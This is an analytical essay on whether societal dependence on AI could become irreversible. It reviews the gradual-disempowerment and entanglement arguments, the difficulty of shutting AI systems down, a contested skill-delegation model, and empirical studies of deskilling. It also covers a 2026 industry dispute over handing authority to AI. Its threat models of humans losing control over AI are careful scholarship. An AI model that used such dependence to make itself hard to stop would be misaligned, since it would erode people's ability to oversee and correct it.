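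By this test, synthetic fertiliser is irreplaceable, because nothing else could supply as much usable nitrogen. The natural gas used to make it is replaceable, since factories can make ammonia with hydrogen from water and renewable electricity instead. Farming was also irreplaceable wherever wild food could not feed everyone.

The lack of a substitute may also be temporary. Chemical companies did little work on alternatives to CFCs in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, but resumed their research when a treaty looked possible. The absence of an alternative today is therefore weak evidence that none could exist, especially where nobody has had a reason to develop one.

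### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is the most famous supposed case of a country giving up a powerful technology. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then abandoned them and returned to the sword for more than two centuries. The book appealed to people who hoped that the world could give up nuclear weapons.

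Historians doubt that Japan gave up guns. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled the country from 1603, restricted and licensed guns but did not abolish them, and regional lords kept stocks of them. The historian David Howell has shown that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to hunt and to drive wild boar and deer from their crops. Soldiers fired them less because the shoguns had defeated their rivals at home, and after 1638 the country had no major war for over 200 years.

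The Japanese therefore needed guns much less for war, but they still had them and knew how to make them. They also had no hostile neighbour close enough to exploit any weakness. The arrival of American warships in 1853 ended that security, and Japan's rulers quickly began to buy and build modern weapons.

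## Arguments and models of irreversible dependence on AI

Japan could neglect its guns for two centuries because no nearby rival was ready to exploit the weakness. A company or government that gave up AI today would face competitors that kept it. The main arguments that dependence on AI could become irreversible rely heavily on this competitive pressure. People have used capable AI for only a few years, so these arguments are forecasts that nobody can test yet.

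### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to seize power. In the paper's account, the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people: companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe and repeat them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

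In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies profit by making what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would no longer reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers wanted.

Governments would change in a similar way. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can more easily ignore what citizens want. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could do the same. Governments also need police and soldiers willing to carry out their orders, and automated forces would remove that limit on their power. In culture, ideas that badly harmed the people who held them used to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas.

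Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI and share out the money would only move the problem. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

Skills could disappear even before AI replaced anyone. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, and the resulting shortage will make AI more necessary. People might still welcome the early stages of dependence. In one scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. In Harari's account of early farming, foragers camped a little longer beside the wheat each generation, and they also saw the benefits first.

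Farmers could not go back because there were too many of them to feed by foraging. People disempowered by AI would instead lack the power to decide to go back, and whoever still had that power might be doing well and have little reason to use it.

The weakest part of the argument is how much of people's influence it attributes to their usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, but in many democracies they have considerable political power and receive state pensions. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. Neither example is conclusive, because countries with many pensioners and countries with oil still need millions of workers. But they do suggest that institutions can keep serving people long after the original reason for doing so has weakened.

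### Entanglement under competition

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a shorter route to the same result. AI systems first write emails and do administrative work, then supervise departments, and eventually manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. The paper calls this "self-reinforcing dependence", because once AI sets the pace, people need more AI to keep up. A company whose managers insist on understanding every decision loses business to its competitors.

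In the last stage, "irreversible entanglement", essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse without AI, and people would have lost the skills to run them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Armed forces would also depend on AI, since a force without it would be no match for one that had it. People would have given up control through steps that each seemed sensible at the time, without ever deciding to surrender it.

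The population ratchet locked farmers in by adding people, but AI could lock a society in by adding work, even without population growth. In a made-up example, an insurer has 100 clerks who each settle 50 claims a day, or 5,000 in total. AI takes over the work and makes it so cheap that the insurer starts selling tiny policies, such as cover for a single train journey. The insurer now settles 100,000 claims a day, so going back to clerks would require 2,000 of them instead of 100.

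Dependence of this kind becomes irreversible only if people cannot do without the added work, such as medical care for patients whom doctors previously had no time to treat. By contrast, an insurer can stop selling cover for train journeys, and its customers would hardly suffer.

The competitive pressure resembles the earlier example of two neighbouring valleys, where a group would lose its land if it alone returned to foraging. A binding agreement would have solved that problem. Companies in the same country are already bound in a similar way, because their government can impose the same rule on all of them. No authority can do this for rival states, so the argument is strongest for armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to feel this pressure themselves, since their own strategy calls for AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command.

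Their account of entanglement is only a few paragraphs long and contains no measurements. They also assume that nobody will pay to keep an alternative, but stock exchanges and airlines paid for alternatives to satellite navigation.

### The right to stop a system

Hendrycks and colleagues say that shutting AI systems down would become too disruptive to be practical. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines this problem in more detail. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system, but no workable way to do the system's job afterwards. For example, a hospital director may have the right to turn off the software that assigns beds, but find it hard to do so because no staff know how to assign them.

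Even if an AI system can be switched off, someone has to notice the problem, find out which systems are involved, and act before other people and machines have used the results. Turning off one copy may leave others running. Extra copies help protect against interruptions of service, but they make a harmful system harder to stop.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this outcome is inevitable. Independent backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed plans for switching over all make it easier to stop using AI. But a backup protects an organisation only if it doesn't share the fault that disabled the main system. Two systems that run on the same model or in the same data centre may fail together.

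They also set a higher standard of proof than most writers on this subject. Anyone who claims that people have permanently lost influence has to explain why every realistic way of regaining it would remain unavailable. Evidence of heavy dependence, or of a failure to recover by some particular date, is not enough. By this standard, the entanglement argument gives good reasons why stopping could be expensive, but it does not establish that a gradual withdrawal over many years would be impossible.

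### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to argue that one of these ways back, relearning lost skills, would become impossible. The model has two quantities that change over time. Human capability, *H*, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). Delegation, *D*, is the share of tasks people hand to AI.

change in *H* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

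change in *D* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

The first term of the first equation describes learning. People learn faster the more they already know (*H* + *ε*), more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*), and only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*). The constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn. The second term describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

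In the second equation, *K* is the capability of AI, where 1 means as good as a human expert. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, and also when others delegate. The standard rates are 0.05 for learning (*α*), 0.03 for forgetting (*β*), and 0.5 for both adoption (*γ*) and imitation (*δ*).

When *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable states. People either have full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no capability left. A society between the two drifts towards one or the other, depending on where it starts.

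Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some randomness and an occasional AI failure.

| Capability of AI (*K*) | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Human capability falls most steeply when *K* is around 0.85, which Park and colleagues call a critical threshold. Near this threshold, a small improvement in AI causes a large loss of human skill in their model. They named their paper after a similar result in ecology, in which more food for prey can destabilise the populations of both predator and prey.

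Park and colleagues also tested remedies with *K* at 0.9. Requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full competence. Requiring 40 per cent raised final capability to 0.528. Frequent AI failures also helped, because they too forced people to practise.

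### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold depends heavily on where the simulated people start. They initially delegate about 10 per cent of their tasks and have a capability of about 0.8, so an AI with a capability of 0.85 is already better than they are.

When *γ* and *δ* are equal, as they are here, the second equation means that delegation grows whenever *D* is greater than *H* − *K*. At the start of the simulation with *K* at 0.85, *H* − *K* is −0.05 and *D* is 0.1, so delegation grows immediately. If people had started with full capability (*H* = 1) and delegated only 2 per cent of their tasks, delegation would have fallen to zero even with an AI at 0.9, because *H* − *K* would have been 0.1, well above 0.02.

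A diagram in the paper's supplement confirms this. People who start at 0.95 and delegate 2 per cent stay close to full capability for every value of *K* below 1. Park and colleagues report that the threshold stays between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they change the model's other settings, but they did not vary the starting point in that check. The figure of 0.85 is therefore not a general property of AI.

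The equations do have a sharp limit at *K* = 1. Once AI is better than a fully competent person, the independent state is no longer stable, and people end up delegating everything unless something outside the model stops them. This prediction is more serious than the threshold at 0.85 because it doesn't depend on how skilled people are at the start.

### How long relearning would take

Park and colleagues argue that people who had lost a skill could hardly ever regain it, and that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. In their supplement, they estimate that capability would take about 2,000 time steps, or 100/*α*, to climb from 0 to 0.5.

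Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people delegate nothing, *D* is 0 and the forgetting term disappears:

change in *H* = *α*(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)

The time needed to get from 0 to 0.5 is then

ln(102) ÷ 1.01*α* ≈ 4.6/*α*

With *α* at 0.05, this is about 92 steps. Progress speeds up because each bit of skill makes the next easier to learn, but the estimate of 2,000 comes from treating the very slow initial pace as constant. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same *ε*, which is what the equation yields if people start at 0.01 instead of 0.

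Relearning takes about as long as forgetting. If people delegated everything, their capability would fall from 0.8 to 0.05 in about 92 steps. If they then delegated nothing, it would return to 0.8 in about 82.

In this model, people therefore stay trapped because they keep delegating. Suppose human capability has fallen to 0.05, AI is at 0.9, and people cut delegation to 1 per cent but remain free to delegate more. AI is so much better than they are that delegation rises back above half within about ten steps, long before they have relearned much. To escape, they would have to keep delegation close to zero for dozens of steps, even though AI could do the work better. Competition between companies or states, which the model leaves out, would make this harder still.

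This changes what a society would need to do to keep its dependence reversible. If lost skills were nearly impossible to relearn, it would have to prevent the loss in the first place. If the difficulty is getting people to accept worse results while they relearn, then rules, subsidies and agreements between competitors could help even late in the process. But the calculation assumes that someone can still teach the skill or that good instructions survive. If *ε* were exactly 0, people who had lost a skill completely could never begin to relearn it.

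### Whether a collapse has begun

To compare the model with real AI systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four tests (covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by human experts' scores and averaged the results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, just above the supposed threshold. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its average to 0.83, but GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, and much stronger models have followed.

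If 0.85 were a real tipping point, human capability should have been falling steeply somewhere for more than three years. No profession as a whole is known to have lost most of its competence in that time. This counts against the threshold, but not decisively, because the model does not specify how long a time step lasts. Park and colleagues used studies of students, doctors, pilots and drivers to estimate separate rates of forgetting for several skills. Under complete delegation, capability would halve in about eight months at the rate for doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and in about 29 years at the rate for pilots.

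Few people have delegated everything to AI, and passing an exam is not the same as doing a job. Both facts could reasonably explain why the predicted collapse has not happened. For the same reasons, exam scores cannot show when a society has crossed the threshold, although Park and colleagues use them that way. They accept that the threshold is a hypothesis from the model, not an established fact. A better test would be to follow one profession for years, measuring how much its members delegate and how well they work without help.

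### The fit to school test scores

The paper's main evidence from real populations comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Average mathematics scores in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their model to 102 scores from 15 countries and report that it accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation.

These scores cannot test the threshold. Park and colleagues measured delegation by the share of people with internet access, but a pupil with internet access may still do all of their own work. The data also end in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. The more fundamental problem is that they fitted only the first equation, with delegation as an input. The threshold depends on the second equation, in which people delegate more as they become less capable.

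The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because countries differ in mathematics much more than most of them change in two decades. A model that predicted no change would probably fit well too. Park and colleagues say that their model needs only three parameters, compared with 16 for a simple exponential decline, which has a separate starting level for each country. But their equation also needs a starting level for each country, presumably its first score. They compare the models using BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. Their model scores 521 and the exponential one 547, but counting 15 starting levels would add about 69 to their score and make it the worse of the two.

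The timing suggests other causes too. The OECD average fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018, and by 17 between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show that the internet caused the decline.

### AI that teaches

The model assumes that people learn nothing from a task they delegate. This is doubtful, since AI can explain its work, set exercises and give hints. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who got hints from AI instead of answers lost no skill. They interpret this as less delegation, but it also shows that people can use AI heavily without delegating the thinking.

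A small change to the first equation shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose people delegate every task but learn as much from watching AI and asking it questions as they would from doing the work. With the standard settings, their capability would settle at about 0.41 instead of falling to 0. If they learned half as much, it would settle at only about 0.04. So learning from AI would prevent a collapse by itself only if AI were a very good teacher and people wanted to learn from it.

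People could also spend the time they save on other skills, which Park and colleagues tested with a two-skill version of the model. As long as AI can do only one of the skills, people who put all the time they save into the other end up slightly more capable overall. If AI can do both, both skills collapse. The first result fits the history of calculators, which took over arithmetic and little else, but it is less reassuring about a technology that keeps taking on new kinds of work.

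### Resistance and rival suppliers

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, people hardly respond to losing their jobs and influence, which Jedlička finds implausible. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the textile workers did.

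Countries may also respond differently. The European Union regulates AI more strictly and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore expects several paths instead of the single global one that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A country that delegated less to AI would keep people who knew how to work without it, and other countries could learn from them, which could make dependence easier to reverse.

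These are good reasons to doubt that a society would slide into dependence smoothly and unopposed, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would become dependent. The machine breakers lost, as Jedlička acknowledges, and Britain kept its looms. Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs and businesses rely on it. Their number will grow as a society becomes more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect competitors to displace those who resist and AI-equipped security forces to make protest less effective. Jedlička grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before anything interrupted them.

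A different objection is that customers can switch to another AI company if theirs raises its prices or its system fails. Sienicki and Sienicki list alternative suppliers among the things that keep a local failure from spreading. This choice protects customers from dependence on a particular company, but not from dependence on AI in general. Illich made the same distinction about cars, since a driver can choose between many makes and still be unable to reach the shops on foot. Competition between suppliers may deepen the dependence, because it makes AI cheaper and better, which gives people more reason to delegate to it.

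### The November 2026 dispute

In most of these arguments, people slide into dependence without choosing it, but in November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should choose it. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) described one view as common inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees there believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it authority would be irrational or even unethical.

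Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

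Leaders of rival companies disagreed, though without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta and wrote the entanglement argument with two others, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called the belief in a handover "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, and added that only some of them think a handover would be good.

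Amodei replied the same day. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), in Newsweek, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He said that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

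Mills relied partly on unnamed sources, and everyone quoted from the AI companies has a commercial interest in their public image. The companies' stated positions are also closer than the argument suggests. Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", Amodei says AI must be accountable to democratic processes, and both companies continue to automate more work.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is real, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, because their scenario consists almost entirely of tasks. A government could hand over its tax assessments, benefit decisions and border checks one at a time without ever voting to let AI govern. Amodei accepts that some automation may have to slow down or stop, for example if it threatens severe job losses or if AI helps to build its successors without enough human supervision. Anthropic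 already delegates a great deal to AI. According to The Straits Times, the company said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September.

Castro also quotes Harari, who described farming as a luxury trap more than a decade earlier. Harari's greatest fear about AI is that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", because finance, politics and science will have become too complicated for them. People in that position might keep every legal right to take decisions back from AI but be unable to tell which ones they should take back.

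## What happens to people's skills when AI help is removed

People who could no longer do a task themselves would find it hard to take it back from AI. Park and colleagues based their equations partly on studies of students, doctors and pilots who had worked with AI or automation and then had to work without it. A poor result in such a study can mean that people lost a skill, that they never acquired it because AI did the work while they were supposed to be learning, or that they still have it but try less hard.

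Short tests often fail to distinguish people who have stopped trying from people who never learned the skill. This matters for reversibility because a reason to try again may be enough for the first group, but the second needs to be taught.

### Mathematics students in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version designed to protect learning, or without AI. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on an exam that everyone took unaided, so a student who would have scored 60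 would have scored about 50.

The protective version gave hints instead of answers. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students who used it did 127 per cent better in practice, but their exam scores only matched those of students who had practised alone. The hints therefore prevented the harm without improving exam results, which suggests that how well people work with AI is a poor guide to what they have learned.

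The students were still learning the material and took each exam soon after practising, so their lower scores mostly show that they learned less, not that they forgot what they already knew.

### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors. The AI group scored 17 per cent lower, or about two grades, a gap that would arise by chance about 1 time in 100. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

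Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six ways people used the assistant. In three of them, people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and their average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. In the other three, people left more of the thinking to AI, and their average scores ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. But the AI group had only 26 members, an average of about four per pattern. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were more interested in Trio.

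*AI assistance coding skills*, a summary from Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Experience therefore did not guarantee that people would learn a new tool while using AI.

None of these programmers lost a skill, because they had not known Trio before. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, describes the same problem among medical trainees in the New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025): "We're increasingly calling it never-skilling."

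### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also try less hard. They ran three randomised trials with 1,222 adults in the United States. Some people worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5, and others worked alone. The researchers then took the AI away and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip a problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

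| Trial | People analysed | Solved (AI group) | Solved (control group) | Skipped (AI group) | Skipped (control group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but in the AI group even people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The second trial avoided this bias by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems also became small enough to be due to chance.

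Giving up explains only part of the gap. Of the problems that people attempted, the AI groups solved roughly 71, 79 and 83 per cent in the three trials, compared with 83, 83 and 90 per cent for the control groups. Adults are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions within a quarter of an hour. The control groups had just practised on their own, so the AI groups may have missed useful practice without losing any skill.

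In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The hints may explain this difference, but the people who asked for them could also have been more motivated or more able to begin with. That was probably true of the people in the AI group who said they had not used the assistant, because they solved 89 per cent, far more than the control group, which also had no help from AI.

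Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. People who have just lost a convenient tool may skip a few problems out of annoyance, then work normally the next morning.

### Mixed results and a small body of evidence

Other trials found less harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI did no worse once the AI was removed, and those with less education did slightly better. However, the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so they may have remembered what the AI had told them.

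*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could request AI help. Everyone was better at the puzzles afterward than before, but people who could get help cheaply improved by about a third less than people with no AI. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 10, so the evidence is weak.

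In a November 2026 Stanford University review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers they examined for the latest update, 201 used a randomised trial or a similar design, but only 32 met the standard. Most of the research was on university students and other adults.

Some of the newer trials conflict with the Turkish one. In two of them, American college students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better afterwards, when they no longer had AI. Walker and colleagues think asking for explanations instead of finished work may account for the difference, but they say this is not yet established. A few trials found that gains lasted between three days and a week, but nobody has shown whether they last longer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*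 (2026) argues that the trials do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss either.

### Ten years of mathematics exercises

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of everyday AI use in records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can quickly paste a word problem into a chatbot, but graph problems are harder to give to one because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI to avoid work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

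Over eleven quarters, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27 per cent in college and 31 per cent in high school. It didn't change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use AI. In supervised tests, students spent as long on word problems as before, but their odds of answering one correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. The true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. A 25 per cent fall means that if 60 per cent of students would otherwise have got a question right, about 53 per cent now did. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, presumably because students used AI during the test.

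This is the best evidence so far that AI is affecting what people learn outside experiments. However, the researchers could not see who used AI, and word problems require more reading than graph problems. Worse reading skills caused by something else, such as school closures during the pandemic, could explain part of the fall in supervised scores. Because the platform tested new students each year, the result suggests that recent students learned less than earlier ones, not that anyone forgot what they knew.

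### Endoscopists before and after AI

Studying experienced doctors is a better way to test whether people lose a skill they have had for years. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four clinics in Poland introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed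 about the same.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall, because anything else that changed at the same time could have caused it. The clinics' workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, including those with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended a screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have hurried more, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

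The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. In earlier trials, AI increased detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become less careful even when AI was helping them, or something unrelated to AI had changed. A comparison with similar clinics that did not introduce AI could have helped settle this, because if detection had fallen there too, AI was probably not the cause.

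*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling among doctors apart from the Polish result. Two other studies could have confirmed that result but did not.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often the doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm, rather than adenomas. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the increase almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did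 few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The examinations after AI took place an average of four to six months later than those with it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. This is possible, but nobody tested the Norwegian doctors without AI during the months when they were using it, so their skill could have declined and recovered, or stayed the same throughout. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The study was also too small to rule out a fall in their detection rate from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

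*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a single centre in Japan that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. But the doctors also gained experience in that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The Polish result is therefore not yet good evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse, though it does justify better studies.

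### Pilots and flying by hand

Airlines have relied on automation for much longer. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Park and colleagues put the failure rate for basic tasks of this kind at 38 to 44 per cent, which would be six or seven of the 16 pilots.

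Park and colleagues treat the 38 per cent as a loss of skill over about 20 years of flying. This assumes that nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks, but nobody had tested the same pilots early in their careers, so some may never have done them well.

In January 2013, after noticing an increase in errors during manual flying, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions were suitable. In 2017 it urged airlines to use training to keep pilots proficient in manual flying. Both were recommendations, and neither set a minimum number of hours.

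If the simulator results are typical, pilots need to practise more than steering by hand, because their main weakness was working out where they were and what to do next. Rules that require people to practise without AI could likewise fail if people practise only the manual part of their work. For example, a programmer who types out code that AI has designed gets no practice at design, which matters more than typing.

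### Whether a lost skill comes back

None of these studies measured how long people take to regain a skill they lost through using AI. Park and colleagues say that the Turkish students who got hints "recovered fully", but those students' exam scores never fell behind.

Older research on memory is more encouraging. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he had forgotten much of them, and found that relearning them took less time than learning them had. If the same is true of professional skills, an experienced doctor whose detection rate has fallen should improve faster than a trainee who starts at the same level. Park and colleagues' model leaves this out, because its speed of learning depends only on a person's current skill, not their past skill. But recognising a flat growth in the bowel is very different from reciting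 syllables, and nobody has tested how quickly doctors relearn it.

It is also unclear which kind of practice works best. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, as saying, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

### Who could teach it again

If a whole generation has lost a skill, relearning it depends on finding a teacher. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary, and brought the lessons back in 2015. The gap was short, so many older officers had learned the method as students.

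By the twentieth century, Hawaiians had lost the traditional art of crossing the open ocean without instruments. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the small Micronesian island of Satawal, where people still practised a similar art, guided a canoe from Hawaii to Tahiti. He later taught Nainoa Thompson, a Hawaiian who navigated the same route in 1980. A skill can therefore return after many generations, but this one returned because people elsewhere had kept a similar one. Jedlička's point that countries may adopt AI at different rates matters for the same reason. If every country stopped training people in a skill at about the same time, there might be nobody left who could teach it.

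If a profession stopped teaching a skill today, someone who had just finished training at 25 could still pass it on for 40 years before retiring at 65, though probably less well towards the end if they seldom used it. The greater danger is that nobody notices the skill is being lost, because trainees who use AI can produce good work without having learned to do it themselves.

AI could also teach people, since the trials in which it gave hints and explanations suggest that they can learn from it without the harm that comes from copying its answers. This would help a society that wanted to withdraw from AI gradually, but not one whose AI had suddenly stopped working.

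## How institutions fare when AI is banned, withdrawn or fails

Some institutions have already lost an AI system suddenly, because a government banned it, a customer stopped using it or it broke down. Each case is a small test of how far institutions can reverse their present dependence on AI. But an organisation that replaces one company's AI with another's shows only that it can do without the first company's. To find out whether it depends on AI itself, we would have to see how it works without any.

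### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded. ChatGPT was only four months old, but some Italian programmers complained that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. This figure is based on one measure, whether a programmer released a new version of a program that day. About 2.4 per cent of programmers who listed an employer normally did so on a given day, and the block lowered that share by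 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and programmers who listed no employer were unaffected on every measure.

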